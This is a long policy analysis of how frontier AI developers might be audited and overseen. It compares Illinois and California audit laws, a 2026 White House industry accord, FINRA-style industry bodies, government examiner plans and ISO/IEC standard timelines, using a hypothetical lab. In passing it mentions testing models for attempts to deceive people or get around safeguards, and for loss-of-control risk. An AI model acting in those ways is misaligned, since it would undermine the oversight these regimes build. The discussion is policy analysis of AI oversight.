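An Illinois auditor has more grounds for reporting problems than an auditor of ISO/IEC 42001. Larkfield cannot leave internal use out of the scope, because the statute determines what the framework must cover. If the framework did not cover securing the files of unreleased models, the auditor could report that as a deviation too.

But Larkfield could still pass with a limit of 50 points, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor is free to call the limit dangerously high, but the Act does not require an opinion on it, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has little reason to volunteer one. A vague framework also makes the audit easier to pass, because the auditor can test a promise to run a named experiment before each release much more rigorously than a promise to take "appropriate steps".

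Larkfield might therefore respond to the audit by promising less. Legislators can reduce that temptation by setting minimum requirements, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests, or by giving an official the power to reject a weak framework, but Illinois has done neither.

State officials may not see the whole audit report either. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If they request access, the Act again provides for a version "with redactions". Larkfield could argue, perhaps correctly, that its virus results are too dangerous to disclose. Officials would then know that it had deviated from its framework, but not by how much.

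Another section, however, exempts any unredacted audit report held by the two offices from public-records requests. The drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold one, perhaps after an investigation or a lawsuit, although the engrossed text gives officials no express right to demand it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should at least survive. Giving officials the full report in confidence would be simpler, since the Act already protects such copies from public release.

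Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes the bill's sponsor, who argued for "responsible safeguards" before a preventable catastrophe occurs. The audit makes it more likely that someone will notice when a developer neglects a safeguard it promised.

### California's independent verification organisations

California took up audits again in 2026. On 9 September the governor signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

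SB 813 changed a great deal after March 2025. The version from that month, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have protected companies from civil liability for harm caused by AI that had been certified by a private body designated by the attorney general. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. People harmed by a certified model could have lost their right to compensation.

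The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that by June 2026 legislators were considering a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still carries a summary of that version, under which the commission would have designated IVOs, charged fees and adopted regulations. The final law creates no commission and gives a smaller task to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which must develop criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final one by 37 to 0.

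The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and remains independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or lax cybersecurity.

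Larkfield could hire an IVO to judge whether a limit of 50 points is reasonable, as well as whether staff applied it. The Illinois Act does not require an auditor to judge whether a limit is reasonable. An IVO is designated for its expertise in assessing risk and choosing the methods for doing so, and it does not have to conduct compliance audits. But a company with a weak limit is the least likely to pay voluntarily for an opinion on whether that limit is reasonable.

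SB 813 leaves developers a modest legal incentive to be audited. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit to a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". That description is fair, and the framework is very different from the 2025 proposal.

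Virginia has only commissioned a study of IVOs. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to assess whether the state should have a framework for them. The Assembly's companion Act, *Chapter 426*, requires the report by 1 November 2026.

### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, starting on 1 January 2029. The bill defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are "necessary for compliance with state law" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

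The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* shows that the definition in a 2025 version was narrower and applied only to audits that a state statute required. SB 53 requires no audit, so a voluntary audit of Larkfield's framework would not have been subject to the rules. The final definition probably covers such an audit, because SB 53 requires Larkfield to comply with the framework and the auditor would be checking the controls Larkfield uses to do so. A laboratory that only measured how much the model helped novices would probably fall outside the definition because it would be testing the model, not the company's controls. It is less clear whether the definition covers an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because Californian law does not require that certificate but Larkfield may use the same procedures to meet both ISO/IEC 42001 and SB 53.

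Auditors must give the agency a description of how they work, including any standards they apply. The law lists ISO and NIST standards as examples. The agency will publish this information, so a customer could see whether an auditor follows a recognised standard or its own method. Registration is not a state endorsement, and the agency does not have to test an auditor's competence before registering it.

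The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own work, so a firm that designed Larkfield's risk process could not audit it. They also may not assign anyone who, as a Larkfield employee in the previous 12 months, was materially involved in the subject of the audit, and nobody may seek a job with Larkfield while auditing it. The audit report must disclose gaps in the evidence and in the auditor's access, which would help readers tell a clean result based on a thorough examination from one where the company withheld important files.

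Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules largely by following their own profession's standards. Certifiers accredited to audit management systems have no equivalent option, although they can list their accreditation in the register. The big accounting firms may therefore find it easier to enter this market than the certifiers that already audit developers against ISO/IEC 42001.

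The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond, and refer it to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

### Auditing before the standards are ready

Business groups object that states are building audit systems before anyone has agreed what auditors should check. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, raised concerns in 2025 that AI auditing was still developing and audits would be costly, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because objective standards were lacking, as Citizen Portal reported from a committee hearing. The Chamber warned that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust".

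If each state set its own audit standard, Larkfield might also have to pay for several overlapping audits. So far the three disclosure laws are similar enough that this is mostly a future concern, and Cooley thinks a developer could build one compliance programme for California and New York. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and avoid duplication where practicable. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal regime that includes equivalent audits, if one is created and Congress has not already overridden the state laws.

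Supporters respond by comparing AI audits to financial audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition told the same hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. But the comparison partly supports the Chamber, because a financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, while an auditor of Larkfield has no comparable rule about how much help with viruses is too much.

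The supporters have a stronger case for the simpler parts of an audit. An auditor does not need an agreed limit on catastrophic risk to find that Larkfield skipped a test it had promised, or that the person responsible for safety had no power to delay a launch. Illinois can start with those checks while standards for the harder ones develop.

California's laws leave several years for this work. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the laws as infrastructure for later audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". But Illinois developers must start hiring auditors from 1 January 2028, the date by which California is due to have its criteria for IVOs, and a year before California must open its register. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore have to choose many of their own methods, and later standards may well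 draw on those methods.

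## Federal oversight in the United States: company pledges, an industry-funded body or a government examiner

State laws can hold Larkfield to its own promises, but none of them lets an official decide how much help its models may give with viruses or stop it from releasing a model. Several federal plans would go further, but they differ over who would write the rules, who would pay, who would examine developers and who, if anyone, could block a release.

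The federal government restricted two developers' models in the summer of 2026 without published rules for doing so. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to get its models released. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The government has since lifted both restrictions.

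An executive order from early June had set out a gentler procedure, whose main element was a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers could give national security agencies access to a model for up to 30 days, but that the agencies would have no authority to approve or block its launch.

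Officials completed the details in early August, around the time of a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did not publish the details and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A small company close to building a frontier model has good reason to complain, because it cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has not seen.

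### The White House accord

The administration's own approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, instead of xAI. Meta signed the accord although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that the accord is much less demanding. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Code, are not among the six.

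The accord has four layers of control. They resemble the "three lines" model that many large companies use, best known in the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. In a bank, the managers who make loans are the first line, since they take the risks and have to control them. The second line is a risk department that advises those managers, monitors them and challenges them when they lend too freely. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board.

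| Layer of the accord | Closest part of the three lines model | Date announced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment | First line | Roadmap by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found | Parts of the second and third lines | Team formed by 31 December |
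| An external auditor or evaluator | None, because outside auditors are not one of the three lines | Auditor hired by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board | The board, which oversees all three lines | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The second layer is mostly internal audit. Mascellino describes a team that checks whether controls operate as intended, not whether they are strict enough. In a bank, the risk department would object to a reckless lending limit before any audit. The accord has no clear equivalent of that department, so if Larkfield signed it, the people who chose the 50-point limit might never have to defend it to a specialist colleague.

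Supporters argue that companies can act faster than legislators. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six companies agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing, while the European Union took more than three years to get from its first request to one listed AI standard. The accord also covers training, which some developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may leave out. It makes a board committee responsible for following up problems, so directors would find it hard to claim they did not know about them.

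The dates are less demanding than they look. The White House said that companies would have "minimum internal standards" by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so each company can write its own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but none of the December dates applies to that work. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 30 December 2026 and still have no audit report a year later, without penalty. The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, so a company would face no penalty for hiring one with no experience of AI.

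Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord does not rule out later laws.

The administration can still apply pressure informally. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the events of June, developers have reason to take such warnings seriously, but they still cannot look up which test results would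 trigger an improvised export control.

### How FINRA works

Many executives prefer a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, self-regulatory organisation for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Broker-dealers must belong to FINRA and pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

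Suppose brokers are selling risky bonds to pensioners who don't understand them. FINRA, a private body, can draft a rule against this, which takes effect with the force of law once the SEC approves it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and can penalise a firm that breaks the rule. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

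Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas, a Harvard Law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, thinks they suit technical fields that change faster than a federal agency can. A private body can hire engineers at market rates, which he puts at roughly $1 million a year. He also argues that it would now be more independent than an agency. After the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private non-profit.

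### Three designs for an industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July 2026. Under this proposal, a new standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". These companies would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.

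The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but later the body would have its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model from any country would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

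Google, which owns DeepMind, had published a similar plan three weeks earlier. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) and gives more attention to audits of companies. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and auditors would check every year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had kept to the framework. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could check models against them. The FARO could base some of its rules on ISO and ANSI standards, so this plan gives existing standards a larger role than Hassabis does.

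The early audits Google proposes would be gentler than those in Illinois. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report and sent it to the FARO in confidence. If an auditor discovered that Larkfield had skipped a virus test, Larkfield could quickly put that right, which is good for safety, but Google does not specify whether the final report would still have to mention the skipped test. The public would not see the report, whereas Illinois requires a published summary and a redacted copy. Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

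Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before either of them, and his proposal is the most detailed. It would be compulsory from the start for any company with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its staff would examine developers throughout a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models meant only for a developer's own use would have to pass safety tests. Hassabis's review, by contrast, would take place before release, so a model that Larkfield kept for its researchers might never go through it.

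The supervisor in Thomas's design would be a federal agency built out of CAISI (now CAISSI). It could ask the industry body to write a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because the body would otherwise be tempted to write one set of rules and stop. The body would conduct examinations and impose light penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would keep the power to impose large fines or suspend a model already in use.

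All three designs put both independent members and industry on the board. Hassabis told Axios that he wants an independent majority that includes winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He is less interested in eminent scientists than in people with judgment and political skill who are used to confronting companies, because the board would approve rules and settle disputes that its staff had prepared. Developers would elect the industry members instead of each having a seat.

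Thomas would fund the body with a levy on companies that provide computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. If those customers spent $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million, enough to pay 300 engineers $1 million each. No single developer could defund the body by withholding its contribution.

Hassabis's proposal won unusually broad support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. Sacks, who generally opposes regulation of technology, thought it better than direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version under the SEC, which the White House was reviewing in July. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, but in September the administration instead went ahead with the accord, which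 creates no such body. Thomas has suggested that the president could begin without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. A compulsory body would still need a new law.

### Capture, incumbents and FINRA's record

Critics fear that the industry would control its own regulator, and they cite FINRA as evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors. According to Kahn, it labelled no firms in the first year after it gained that power, while the consultancy SLCG counted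 at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not a neutral source, because it advises lawyers in securities disputes.

Thomas replies that a good design can limit capture. Under his proposal, a new independent member would need a majority of the industry members and a majority of the independent ones, and the supervisor could veto any candidate. The supervisor could also enforce the rules itself if the industry body was too lenient. He also expects developers to want their rivals examined, since each rule costs some companies more than others.

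That last argument does not apply to every rule. If a rule required strong protection for model files, a developer that already had it would be glad to see the rule enforced against competitors that did not. But a rule that made every developer pause for tests before a large training run would delay them all, and they might quietly agree to keep it weak. Thomas's design depends on the independent members and the supervisor to keep rules like that strong.

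Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that board seats for public members are enough, and warn that those members can drift towards industry's priorities over time. Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, and Nguyen was the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency. The three compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose splitting the work so that people who take no money from AI companies define what "safe" and "tested" mean, industry pays for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. This would rule out using Thomas's levy to fund standards writing, and they do not name another source of money large enough to replace it.

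Nguyen and colleagues warn that an examiner of frontier models might discover military secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid, a problem FINRA has never had in examining brokers. The body would also be a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. Nguyen and colleagues want rules on who may see which findings to be in place before the first dangerous finding. They also want developers to commit to several years of access and funding in the same agreement, so that a company can't withdraw either when it dislikes a result.

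The large developers might use such a body to protect themselves from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security staff needed for a complicated review, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. Thomas would let the supervisor, not the industry body, decide which companies are covered, because existing members would otherwise define the scope to suit themselves. These measures would help most startups, but they would do less for one whose first frontier model had to pass tests that its larger rivals had helped to write.

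Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the broader complaint that Google is helping to decide which problems count as AI problems. Google would limit the FARO to severe risks and leave matters such as jobs and privacy to other laws. That division is defensible, since few experts on pathogens know much about employment, but it is also a political choice proposed by a company with a large stake in the outcome.

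Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical argument for a voluntary start but insisted on "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, according to Kahn. He also called for independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards.

Hassabis has not said who would decide that the tests had become "effective and robust", or by when. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* supports the plan as far better than nothing, but points out that a body like FINRA still needs a regulator like the SEC above it.

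### A government examiner

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that found California's law too weak, would put the government in charge of both the rules and the examinations. Its August 2026 plan, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

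ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes compliance, which is whether a developer follows its safety framework, from adequacy, which is whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. An Illinois auditor has to assess only compliance. Under ARI's plan, Larkfield's examiners would also have to judge whether the 50-point limit met the federal standard. If it did not, Larkfield could not defend it by showing that staff had applied it faithfully.

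The plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research, in both internally used models and products. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, research and the examiners' findings. It could change the technical details but could not reduce the margin of safety.

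Government teams would test the models, and a standing group of examiners would inspect each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because they can uncover different problems: testers can find that Larkfield's model crossed a threshold and nobody responded, and examiners can find that nobody ran the test.

The government would do all the examinations at first, and private verifiers could help later if enough competent ones exist. In the second phase, a developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would keep a share of the examinations throughout and would never delegate the judgment on adequacy. Developers would pay the verifiers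 through a fund that the regulator administers.

ARI would also let named senior officials halt dangerous work in an emergency. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

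### Amodei's power to block and OpenAI's power to advise

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough.

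Anthropic's accompanying legislative framework (Anthropic, 2026) is more cautious. It offers legislators a range of ways to block or deter unsafe models and suggests that they could begin with a lighter one. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the full version would publish a review of it. In one option, the agency could step in only if the developer had not completed the required work, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or either of them had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger.

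This option would protect developers from an arbitrary official, but it would make the evaluator's opinion decisive. If Larkfield and a qualified evaluator both judged an increase of 25 points acceptable, the agency would have no grounds to stop the release, even if its own biologists disagreed. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

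OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing but leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, as in Illinois, and Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

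Khan (2026) reports in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's plan. The Senate Commerce Committee was also planning to consider frontier AI legislation over the summer, ARI noted. The accord is the only one of these designs now in operation.

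| Design | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who examines | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, with shared standards to follow | The company | Its own team and an auditor it hires | The company |
| Hassabis | The standards body | Mostly industry | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | At first only the developer; later the body, by failing a model |
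| Google | The FARO, under a federal agency | Industry | Independent auditors | Not specified |
| Thomas | The industry body; the supervisor if it fails to act | Users of computing power, through a levy | The body's own staff | The body before deployment; the supervisor afterwards |
| ARI | A federal regulator | The government; developers pay any private verifiers through a fund | Government staff, perhaps with verifiers later | The government, subject to the courts |
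| Anthropic | Congress and an agency | Developers, perhaps through a shared fund | An independent evaluator or the government | An agency, or a court at its request |
| OpenAI | Congress, with CAISI setting standards for assessments | The government for CAISI; developers for audits | CAISI and outside auditors | The developer |

Larkfield could release its model under the accord without telling anyone outside the company about the 25 points. Under OpenAI's plan it could still release the model, but customers and journalists would know what CAISI had found and whether Larkfield had ignored its advice. That publicity might stop a company that depends on cautious business customers, but it would be less likely to stop one that was short of money and a month behind a rival.

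### Expertise, speed and political use

Opponents of a government examiner doubt that it could hire the people it needs. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency industry funding and freedom over pay, but says Congress has never done so and does not let civil servants earn $1 million. CAISI's recent history supports that doubt. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. If experience at a leading developer disqualifies people, the government will struggle to find experts on frontier models.

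ARI suggests recruiting examiners through the special hiring powers of a national laboratory. It expects that, as the number of models grows, the government will run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise, so it leaves room for private verifiers. This approach is plausible for tests of biological and nuclear risks, where federal laboratories already have experts and secret data that companies lack. It is less convincing for loss of control, since most people who study that risk in the largest models work for the developers.

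A slow examiner could also delay useful products. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American state driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported Amodei's reply that libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down. OpenAI would set a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it, for example because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. But this would make the safeguard weakest when several companies released powerful models at once, and legislators who disliked the evaluations could undermine them by cutting CAISI's budget. A short extension for models with worrying early results would reduce that risk with little effect on other developers.

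An official with the power to block models could punish a company for its executives' opinions or favour a rival with better connections. Fear of such political misuse is harder to dismiss after June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the use of export controls against Anthropic unprecedented. Anthropic has proposed that the agency be required to treat equally capable models alike and that developers be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. ARI's 72-hour limit is also meant to guard against political misuse.

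Supporters of a government examiner can reasonably reply that officials have already stopped releases without published standards, deadlines or appeals. A law that provided these would give Anthropic more security than it had in June, but only if Congress also limited the use of export controls to stop releases. Otherwise an administration that lost in court under the new law could go back to using export controls.

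## Who can keep standards up to date

Standards for frontier AI developers will need regular updates. Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to update its tests about every three months, whereas an ISO/IEC committee can spend three years on one text. Critics conclude that a faster body should write the standards for frontier AI. Their argument is strong for practices that are still changing, but slow revision does little harm when a rule doesn't need to change.

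### From proposal to publication

If BSI, the British member of ISO, proposed a companion to ISO/IEC 42001 for frontier developers, the document would go through six stages under the Directives, the joint rulebook of ISO/IEC (2026).

| Stage | What happens | Time and vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | BSI submits an outline and nominates a project leader | Normally 12 weeks; two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least five must supply experts |
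| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Until the experts agree |
| Committee | National bodies comment and the group revises | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote and comment | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, without technical changes | 6 weeks; the same majorities |
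| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

The ballots and the comment period take at least 38 weeks, so roughly three-quarters of a three-year project is spent on drafting, negotiation and administration. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the committee must respond to every comment and try to resolve sustained opposition from any important group.

Roberts and Ziosi give the usual development time as 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year. The shortest route takes about nine months, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, training slides from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge. This route goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry vote, so the proposer needs a nearly finished text at the start.

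The committee must review a first edition within five years of publication. It can then confirm the text for up to 12 years at a time. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. If the committee waited until then to start a revision, and the revision took three years, the new edition would appear in 2031.

The committee can start a revision at any time, but the new text goes through most of the same stages as the original. ISO and IEC can clarify a text within weeks, but a clarification cannot change any requirement, and they do not issue corrections to update outdated information.

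ISO and IEC also have kinds of document that are quicker to produce. A Publicly Available Specification can contain requirements and needs only an eight-week ballot and a simple majority of the participating members that vote. It can reproduce a text by an outside organisation, so the committee could in principle adopt a version of the Berkeley profile this way. It lasts at most six years, after which ISO and IEC must convert or withdraw it. Roberts and Ziosi think these quicker routes are still slow relative to the pace of AI, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted.

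### Ten doublings in three years

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double ten times during a three-year drafting period, a 1,024-fold increase. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on some tasks, so the same trend would take them to more than a dozen years of full-time work before the committee published its standard.

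That projection is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Over three years, that correction raises the projected growth from about a thousandfold to about five-thousandfold. The measure also covers mostly software, so a thousandfold longer horizon does not make a model a thousand times better at helping novices grow viruses. But even if the trend were much slower, the models would change drastically while a committee was writing a standard for them.

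Fixed tests go out of date faster than other parts of a standard. METR had to build harder tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Suppose a committee had decided in 2023 that a hypothetical lab, Larkfield, must stop if its model answered 60 of 100 virology questions correctly. If every new model now scored above 95, the test could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely knowledgeable. Publishing the questions would make the test even less useful, because they could end up in the training data.

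Larkfield's limit of a 10-point increase in novices' success would last longer. It compares people who have the model with people who do not, so it measures the harm more directly. Someone would still have to keep revising the exercise, for example by giving the novices AI agents instead of a chatbot.

Many management duties depend much less on what models can do. However capable its next model is, Larkfield will need a record of which tests staff ran and someone with the authority to stop a launch. A committee could spend three years writing those duties into a standard, and they would still apply when it was finished.

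Some process rules go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that auditors of early language models did not test whether the models could carry out multi-step plans, because people assumed that a model that only produced text could not. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a model to carry out such plans. A rule requiring tests only when the developer changes the model would not have prompted a new test, because outsiders changed how people used the model without changing the model itself.

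### Fairness as a test case

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write AI standards, people in rival organisations, and people in governments and companies who use the standards. They wanted outsiders' views because standards-writers have an interest in more standards. One interviewee said some standards-writers see every problem as one for the ISO to solve.

Their case study was fairness in large language models, a relatively mature subject that the newest systems had made harder. An auditor can check older software that selects job applicants by comparing selection rates. Under the American "four-fifths rule", there may be discrimination if one group's rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. A language model writes text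 for millions of purposes, so there is often no such rate to compare. ISO and IEC had a specification on treating bias, but it did not focus on language models.

The experts also disagreed about whether a committee could settle questions of value. One said software that follows the four-fifths rule would be illegal under British equality law. Some thought standards bodies should give technical guidance and leave the ethical choice to others.

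Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should concentrate on writing management and process standards for "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well. They think newer organisations should handle "leading-edge" technical details, such as how to test the latest models. Under this division, an ISO/IEC standard could require Larkfield to test for biological misuse before each large training run, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could publish the current test method.

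They considered letting new organisations replace the formal bodies altogether, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. But companies needed those standards for their products to work together. Safety standards mainly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write strict ones without outside pressure, which governments and certifiers can apply through the formal bodies.

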